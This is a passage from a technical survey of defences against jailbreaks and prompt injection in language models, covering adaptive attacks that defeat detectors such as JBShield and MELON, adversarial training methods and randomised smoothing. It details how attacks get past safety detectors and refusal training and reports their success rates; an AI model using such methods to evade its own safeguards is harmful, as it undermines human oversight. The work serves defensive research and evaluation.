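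JBShield's second stage adjusts the model's hidden states when the detector finds either signal. With that stage switched on, the attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and attacked it again each time. Across these calibrations, 43.6% to 64.1% of the generated suffixes succeeded against the detector, so the weakness did not depend on one set of thresholds.

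They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Successful suffixes had left unusual traces at layers that the attack did not target. RTV looks for such traces by measuring how closely the hidden states align with the model's refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV then computes how far those numbers are from the ones typical of harmless prompts, and again for plain harmful prompts:

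d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the prompt's list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for the group, and Σ measures how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With only one number, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. If harmless prompts averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a prompt at 0 would have a distance of 3. RTV flags prompts that are far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through and leaves them to the model's refusal training.

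With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had generated against JBShield. It caught a smaller share of prompts than JBShield on some standard attacks: 88% versus 98% for GCG, 72% versus 97% for AutoDAN, and 58% versus 77% for PAIR. JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because its calibration used examples of each attack, while RTV's used no jailbreaks.

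Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of 100 requests and needed an average of 515 steps, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The low rate may partly reflect a poor attack. The loss was supposed to pull prompts towards the harmless group, but the published formula contains this term:

λ / (d² + ε)

With λ = 0.1 and ε close to zero, the term is 0.025 at a distance of 2 from the harmless group and 0.002 at a distance of 7, so minimising it would push prompts away from the group. If the formula is a misprint, the 7% comes from a real attempt to evade the detector, but if the code matches the formula, the term hindered evasion. RTV also accepts prompts that resemble plain harmful requests, and neither attack tried to exploit this.

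All the experiments used Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar did not test RTV against embedding-space attacks that make a model's internal activations look harmless. Other researchers have used such attacks to bypass activation-based detectors.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences in 2025, and Nasr and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Every attack repeated the same loop: propose some inputs, score them, select the best and use them to improve the next proposals. The proposals came from four sources:

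- **Gradients:** standard GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes attack prompts, and training on their scores makes it better at writing them.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Only two of the twelve defences, circuit breakers and RPO, were meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten targeted prompt injection.

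RPO (robust prompt optimisation) adds 20 optimised tokens to the prompt. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, found these tokens by repeatedly picking the jailbreak that worked best against the current tokens, then using a search like GCG to find tokens that made the model refuse it. They reported that RPO cut attack success to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2.

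Zhou and colleagues also ran a white-box test, in which GCG optimised a suffix for 500 steps with the defence in place. The attack succeeded on 1% of requests on Vicuna and on none on Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is weak evidence that RPO works, because their GCG attack had succeeded on only 2% of requests without the defence. Their results on HarmBench were much weaker than the headline figures. Across six attacks, RPO lowered the average success rate on GPT-4 only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

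Against RPO, Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 96% with gradients and 98% with reinforcement learning. The earlier 1% result and the 96% result both came from GCG, so the choice of algorithm does not explain the gap. The two tests took their requests from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

A reinforcement learning attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attacking model received the method section of the defence paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The attack's score combined the probability of a target reply with the HarmBench judge's verdict. The attack produced text, so the objection to embedding-space attacks doesn't apply. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they had not simply fooled the judge.

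They used gradients only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their results are therefore strong evidence that it helps to adapt the attack and give it plenty of feedback, but provide little information about what gradients add.

The prompt-injection defences did no better. Search succeeded in more than 95% of cases against two that rely on prompt wording, and in 96% against a fine-tuned model that had allowed only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. Its success rate was above 90% against three of four detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON reruns an agent with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Search succeeded against it in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker had a full description.

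The human participants attacked only prompt-injection defences. Across 29 combinations of task, model and defence, search succeeded in 69% of cases and people in all of them. A combination counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, while search had a single run of up to 800 queries for each. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search. Many people working separately found more weaknesses than one automated run, but this does not show that a typical person would outperform it.

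### Does a defence need to withstand such strong attackers?

A defence that fails against an attacker with full access may still stop most real attackers, because few people train an attacking model or compute gradients, and many copy a prompt they found online. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say detectors can be useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one limited part of a larger system.

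Their prompt-injection results allow a rough check. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The last column covers only cases where search succeeded.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
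| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, so they would probably help against people who copy known prompts. PIGuard also made the search harder, but with it the agent completed only about half as many useful tasks. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters, hardly reduced even the fixed attack. The objection therefore holds for only some of the broken defences.

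The competition also tested defences against people who did not know whether one was present. With MELON, the share of successful submissions fell on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, it rose on five of six, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%, though a detector is unlikely to have made the attacks easier. These shares are a poor measure of protection because participants differed in skill and effort, and those who had found a working prompt kept submitting shorter versions to earn more points.

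*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a jailbreak defence that paraphrases the user's message. With the defence, attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. These figures are provisional because a simple rule-based judge scored the attacks. Still, they suggest that protection against ordinary attackers can vary greatly between models, so a developer can't assume that even this protection will carry over from one model to another.

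Weaker attackers may also be able to use what a strong attacker finds. Anyone can copy a successful prompt, and some suffixes work on related models, as Checkpoint-GCG showed with Meta-SecAlign. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it. The circuit breaker case also supports strong tests, since the embedding-space attack exposed a weakness in July 2024 that attackers later exploited with ordinary text. That is only one case, and other defences may fail against embedding-space attacks but still resist text attacks.

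Much of the disagreement is about what the defence's developers claimed. Nasr and colleagues say they aim to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. An operator who wants to reduce everyday abuse may care more about the difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that results depend on the attacker's budget and suggests that current methods may give bounded rather than absolute robustness. A developer can reasonably claim that a defence makes attacks harder, but needs to measure how much harder by using an attack designed to overcome that defence.

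### Which defences get re-tested

Researchers who re-test published defences don't choose them at random, so their results may not hold for published defences in general. Schwinn and Geisler picked circuit breakers because the claimed robustness looked too high. Nasr and colleagues aimed for a wide range of techniques but left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which an agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks, because text that arrives later can't change the plan. If they had picked twelve defences at random and broken all of them, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 78% of published defences were breakable.

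They say they omitted such defences because these suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Even so, the twelve defences that failed do not include a design that would have resisted most of these attacks. The design has no direct counterpart for jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the request that the model is supposed to follow.

Unsuccessful re-tests are also less likely to be published, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. We therefore can't infer from the published cases what proportion of defences would survive a good adaptive attack. The test of RTV is an exception because it reports a low attack success rate, but the attackers had built that defence themselves.

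## Adversarial training experiments

In adversarial training, developers attack a model as it learns and update its weights so that it resists the inputs the attack finds. The method has withstood adaptive tests on image classifiers, so researchers have tried to apply it to language models. Several of the resulting models seem robust mainly against attacks like those used in training.

### The min-max objective

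For an image classifier, the objective is:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with δ in an allowed set Δ

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image with the correct label y, δ is the attacker's change to the image, L is the model's error, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the most damaging δ with the weights held fixed. The outer minimum is an ordinary training update on the attacked images. The two steps alternate, so each attack targets the latest weights.

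A language model needs a different loss, because a request has no single correct answer. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply y_bad and a refusal y_safe. The inner attack looks for the δ that makes y_bad most likely, as in token forcing. The update then lowers:

L = −log p(y_safe | x + δ) + log p(y_bad | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The first term, the toward loss, makes the refusal more likely. The second, the away loss, makes the harmful reply less likely. The third, the utility loss, trains the model on ordinary requests x_u with good answers y_u. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request.

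Suppose "Ahoy" is the forbidden reply. The inner attack raises its probability to 50% and leaves the refusal at 10%, so the first two terms add up to 2.3 − 0.7 = 1.6. The update lowers "Ahoy" to 5% and raises the refusal to 60%, which reduces the sum to −2.5. A new attack on the updated weights might raise "Ahoy" back to 30%, and the next update would have to lower it again.

### Fixed attacks and fresh ones

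An approach that needs less compute is to collect successful attacks once and train the model to refuse them. The model then learns from attacks on its old weights, which may not be the ones that work on its new weights. *MixAT* (2025), which presents one of the training methods below, compares the two approaches directly on 40 requests. Generating all the attacks on the original model in advance raised the share of requests broken by at least one test attack from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B (5 to 10 requests) and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B (10 to 21 requests).

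Fresh attacks are still limited to the kinds the training loop can generate, which was the main weakness of the first method to show large gains.

### R2D2: GCG in the loop

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which uses GCG as its inner attack. Optimizing a single GCG prompt took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, too long to start from scratch at every update. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continues to improve them as the model changes. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight prompts, improves each with five GCG steps and updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

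GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and a similar method called TAP.

The GCG test used the same kind of attack as training, but with a longer search. With the published settings, each prompt in the training pool gets about 110 GCG steps over the whole training run, compared with 500 in a standard test. GCG also failed to reach a low loss on the trained model. That could mean the model is robust, or only that it has learned to avoid the particular replies that GCG tries to force. Simple prompts later got past R2D2, as the previous section described.

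### CAT and CAPO: attacks on embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with changes to the request's embeddings. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker takes ten signed gradient steps and may move each token's embedding by a distance of at most r, which is 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

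CAT needs much less computation than R2D2 because its gradient step changes every embedding at once, while GCG tests about 512 candidates for a single token swap. R2D2's five GCG steps need 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per prompt, while CAT's ten steps need 10 of each, or about 128 times fewer passes in total. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

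CAT also changes the away loss from R2D2's −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful reply, to log p. R2D2's loss barely changes once p is small. Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% reduces it by only 0.009, but reduces log p by 2.3. However, log p has no lower limit, so the model could keep reducing it indefinitely. CAT therefore adds cut-offs that almost switch off the toward and away losses once they are low enough.

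A second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

h = log[p(y_safe | x + δ) / p_old(y_safe | x)] − log[p(y_bad | x + δ) / p_old(y_bad | x)]

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

The number h measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful reply towards the refusal. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, and the loss rises again if h exceeds 2. This discourages the model from learning to refuse everything. A Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO withstood GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 test requests. Training Gemma with the same loss but no attack did not make it more robust, so the attack was necessary.

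The training attack is harder to compare with the test attacks here because an embedding change can reach points that no typed text can, but CAT's changes stay close to the original request. A suffix or a complete rewrite goes far outside that range, so robustness to one kind of attack does not imply robustness to the other. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with four data points, and the models were all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

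Results from such tests can vary widely between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, both on Zephyr. *MixAT* reports nearly the reverse, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released CAT model. PAIR's success depends on the attacking model and its budget, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attacker.

### LAT: attacks on hidden states

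In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models against attacks that change the hidden states at several layers, with a separate limit on the change at each layer. They expected hidden states to represent more abstract features than the input does, so that this latent adversarial training (LAT) would remove more of what produces the harmful behaviour. In the targeted version, the attack steers the model towards a specific harmful reply.

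They combined LAT with embedding attacks and refusal training, and compared the result with refusal training alone on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Prefilling remained the most successful attack. This may be because the training changes hidden states only at the positions of the prompt, while a prefilling attacker writes the start of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge counted as harmful were false positives, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained model.

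LAT has been hard to reproduce. In the *MixAT* tests, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released LAT-trained Llama 3 model, but on 67.5% against a copy retrained with the public code. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a more efficient variant and tests it mainly with suffix attacks, the kind its method assumes.

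### MixAT: rewriting the request first

CAT searches only near the original wording. MixAT first rewrites the request with PAP, which draws on 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. It does this in half of the training batches and perturbs the embeddings of the original request in the rest. Another version adds GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples.

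These are the results on Zephyr-7B. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
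| LAT, retrained | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| PAP prompts only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 trained on GCG and resisted it completely, but PAP still broke 65% of requests. Training only on PAP gave resistance to PAP but not to GCG. MixAT also trained on PAP, so its 0% on that attack is weak evidence of general robustness. Its results on PAIR and GCG are more informative because it had trained on neither. Adding GCG to the training lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but GCG was then no longer a new attack. With only 40 requests, the 15% figure for MixAT has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%.

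The *MixAT* researchers also estimated the cost of training Zephyr with each method:

| Method | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |

R2D2 needed about ten times the computing resources of CAT, a much smaller gap than the number of passes suggests. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2's full training run needed about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. These counts don't account for parallel processing, although a GPU can evaluate many GCG candidates at once. They are also based on 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* gives 500.

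### DAT: covering the requests people might write

The methods so far start from a fixed set of harmful requests, or from rewrites of them. In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this starting set is the main problem. A model may resist an elaborate suffix but answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language. Such prompts are ordinary language that the training examples didn't cover, rather than text optimised against a particular model.

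Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to write more varied requests. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict an answer from a prompt but not easily a prompt from an answer. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) explains that it models prompts and responses jointly, so a user can fix the response and have the model fill in a prompt that fits it, which is called inpainting. For example, if the fixed response is a bread recipe, the model would propose different questions that could have led to it.

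DAT training runs as follows:

1. Take a harmful target reply for each of 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training set.
2. Use the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to generate 1,000 candidate prompts for each reply.
3. Run the candidates on the model that needs defending, score its answers with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 best prompts per behaviour.
4. During training, attack the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts as in CAT, and update the weights.

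The loss is:

L = E[ max_δ ( log p(y_bad | x + δ) − log p(y_safe | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL

The first part contains the away and toward losses, averaged over the generated prompts x. The second keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations:

KL = Σ p_old · log(p_old / p_new), summed over possible next tokens

If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the new one gives them 50% each, this penalty is 0.19. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to robustness. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of the embedding change, so the attack is limited only by the number of steps, which is 20 on Llama 3 and 40 on Qwen2.5. The embedding attacks are computed afresh at every update, but the 1,600 prompts are a fixed set chosen with the original model. Producing this set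 requires generating 100,000 prompts and scoring as many answers, in addition to the computation needed for CAT.

### What DAT's results depend on

The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and five attacks. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and the direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. The inpainting attack uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. A request counts as broken if any of an attack's attempts succeeds.

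| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
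| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The inpainting attack exposes a large weakness in the earlier methods. The released Llama 3 model trained with MixAT and GCG failed against at least one attack on only 15% of requests, according to its developers. The figure is 77% when the attacks include inpainting, although the requests and the judge also differ. A later section covers further attacks on CAT and LAT.

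DAT's own advantage is harder to interpret because DAT also used inpainting to generate its training prompts. Without the inpainting attack, the advantage on Llama 3 disappears. The share of requests broken by at least one of the other four attacks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all four, which gives 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT with GCG. However, the test used new requests and many more prompts per request than the training did, so what DAT learned does carry over to new prompts from the same kind of generator. The tests didn't include an attack designed around DAT, or the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method.

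The version trained on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks resisted inpainting slightly better than full DAT, but best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests. This shows that the two parts of the training protect against different attacks. In a separate experiment, raising the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

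### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on natural ones if the generator is accurate enough:

|R_natural − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

Each R is the model's average loss after the worst embedding change to each prompt. R_natural averages over the prompts that go with harmful replies in natural language, and R_generated averages over the prompts that the diffusion model generates. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. ε is the average total variation distance between the natural and generated prompts for a given harmful reply. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

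If a prompt has natural probability q, probability p under the generator and loss ℓ, then the difference between the average losses for a given reply is Σ(q − p)ℓ. Since ℓ is never larger than M in absolute value, this difference is at most MΣ|q − p|, which is 2M times the total variation distance. Averaging over harmful replies gives the bound.

With M = 5 and ε = 0.05, the two average losses differ by at most 0.5. With ε = 1, the limit is 10, which is no help because two numbers between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10.

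ε is unknown and very hard to estimate. Measuring it would require the true probabilities of all the prompts people might write before a given harmful reply. Comparing samples isn't enough, because two large samples of long prompts may have no prompt in common even if they come from the same distribution. Tests could reveal some large gaps. For example, if 30% of natural prompts were in languages that the generator never uses, ε would be at least 0.3. But passing such tests wouldn't show that ε is small. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* also identifies the fidelity assumption as the main limitation of the inpainting attack.

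The training also departs from the theorem in two ways. DAT keeps only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 prompts, so it doesn't train on the generator's distribution, which the bound uses. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would guarantee a finite M, but they removed CAT's cut-offs because doing so improved robustness.

Even with a small ε, the bound applies to an average, so it provides little information about worst-case robustness. An attacker can choose a prompt that has a natural probability of one in a million and hardly affects that average.

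### Why embedding attacks might help against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training against embedding changes should protect a model from changes to its tokens. They study a much simpler model, a linear transformer that receives N solved examples of a regression problem and must answer a new one. During training, an attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to r. During testing, a different attacker changes the last k examples themselves by up to ρ each, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. The model's error under this attack satisfies:

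error ≤ O( (1 + kρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + r⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O( ) notation leaves out constants. A larger r increases the denominator and lowers the bound. If the matrix has two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction is 2 when r = 0, 1 when r = 1 and about 0.12 when r = 2. Intuitively, a change to the input reaches the rest of the model as a change to the embeddings, so training against embedding changes can prepare the model for input changes.

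This shows that such protection is possible, but real models are far from the theory's assumptions. The proof covers a simplified training loss that is an upper limit on the real one, and it requires a particular starting point for the weights. It also assumes that the attacker can change inputs continuously, but tokens are discrete. The last term doesn't shrink as r grows. Lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

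The bound suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss and called the new method ER-CAT. The table gives GCG's success rate and the model's usefulness, measured by how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
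|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT usually improved one measure and worsened the other. These results only weakly support the theory, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could make a model more useful. When they varied the weight of the new term between 0.2 and 1.0, they found no consistent trend. The new term adds only 100 to 200 seconds to a training run of at most about 16 minutes.

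### WARDEN: more weight on hard examples

CAT and its relatives average the loss over all training examples, so a few that the model handles badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change only this averaging. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting of the examples within a set distance of equal weights. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the model, the adversarial loss becomes:

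L = τ · log( (1/n) Σ exp(L_i / τ) )

Here L_i is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and τ controls the reweighting. Each example's weight in the update is proportional to exp(L_i / τ). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 38% of the weight when τ = 10, close to an equal share, and 79% when τ = 1. WARDEN either learns τ during training or recalculates it at each step. Since the attacks stay the same, the extra computation is small.

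Adding WARDEN helped most where attacks had succeeded most often against the original method. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate across four attacks fell from 44.1% with CAPO to 20.6% with WARDEN added. On Zephyr, it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% with CAT to zero, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Much of that drop in attack success could come from an unusually weak baseline, because the 6.25% was for a retrained CAT model and the released one was at 1.25% in the same test.

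Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on 40 requests, presented either plainly or using human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN or GCG. They left out PAP, PAIR and TAP, the three attacks that had worked best against CAT in the *MixAT* tests. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### How much usefulness the training costs

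Adversarial training seems to reduce performance slightly on multiple-choice benchmarks and much more in conversation. MixAT lowered Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 60.8% to 59.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 98% to 40%. In Fu and Wang's tests, CAT lowered Mistral's win rate from 91% to 15.8%.

Part of the difference comes from the chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that standard knowledge benchmarks run without it, while safety tests use it. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat and still score well on the benchmarks. They found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It had learned to associate commands with harm because most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands. Rephrasing harmful requests as polite questions also got it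 to answer them.

Over-refusal figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. The undefended Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest requests in the MixAT evaluation but 66% in the DAT evaluation. Within the DAT evaluation, Llama 3 answered as many requests when trained with DAT as with CAT, but Qwen2.5 answered fewer with DAT. Qwen2.5's score on an easy science test also fell with DAT, from 86.2% to 81.6%.

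Developers can adjust this trade-off after training if they store the changes as a separate set of weights, called an adapter. *MixAT* multiplied the adapter by different factors before adding it to the original Zephyr model. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

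## Randomised defences and proofs of robustness

I²-GCG reduced the robustness of four deterministic defences to almost zero but left that of three randomised ones between 62% and 88%. Randomised defences change the input before the model or filter reads it, so an attacker can't know exactly which text will arrive. The randomness makes these defences hard to test by attack, but it also allows researchers to prove limited guarantees about them.

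### SmoothLLM and related defences

Adversarial suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes use of this:

1. Copy the prompt N times and randomly change q% of the characters in each copy. With q = 20, "Draw a star" might become "Drqw a st4r".
2. Have the model answer every copy.
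3. Use a judge to decide which answers are harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, return one of the harmless ones.

The vote suppresses attacks that work only occasionally. With ten copies, an attack that works on each copy with 20% probability wins the vote 0.6% of the time, while one that works with 60% probability wins it 63% of the time.

With scattered character changes and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The GCG suffixes came from searches on the undefended models. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt in ordinary language, so it has no fragile suffix to break. It still succeeded on 47% of requests against Vicuna (down from 82%) and 25% against GPT-4 (down from 50%).

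The defence multiplies the number of answers the model must generate, and the noise makes them worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 64.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. Changing one continuous block of characters instead gave 70.3% accuracy but protected less well against GCG.

To recover the lost accuracy, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original prompt unless every copy leads to a harmful answer. They report that it resists GCG and PAIR about as well as the standard version. Taken literally, though, this rule would let a fragile suffix through, because the attack would fail on the copies and the model would then answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. Anyone who reuses this variant should check what the code does.

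Other defences use different kinds of noise. *SemanticSmooth*, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), rewrites the prompt in ways that keep its meaning, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings. Self-denoised smoothing masks random tokens and has the same model fill in the gaps before a vote. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that this method was designed for text classification and that its developers claimed no guarantee against jailbreaks.

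Chen and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and two defences that alter each token with probability β, one by masking it and the other by replacing it with a random token. A diffusion language model then tries to restore readable text before passing it on.

### Why the high scores may come from a failed search

The table gives the measured robustness of the two token defences with β = 0.25. Where there are two figures, the first is for suffixes optimised on the undefended model and the second is for the white-box attack.

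| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 86% → 86% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 80% |
| Random replacement | 92% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 82% |
| SmoothLLM, white-box only | 62% | 68% | 64% |

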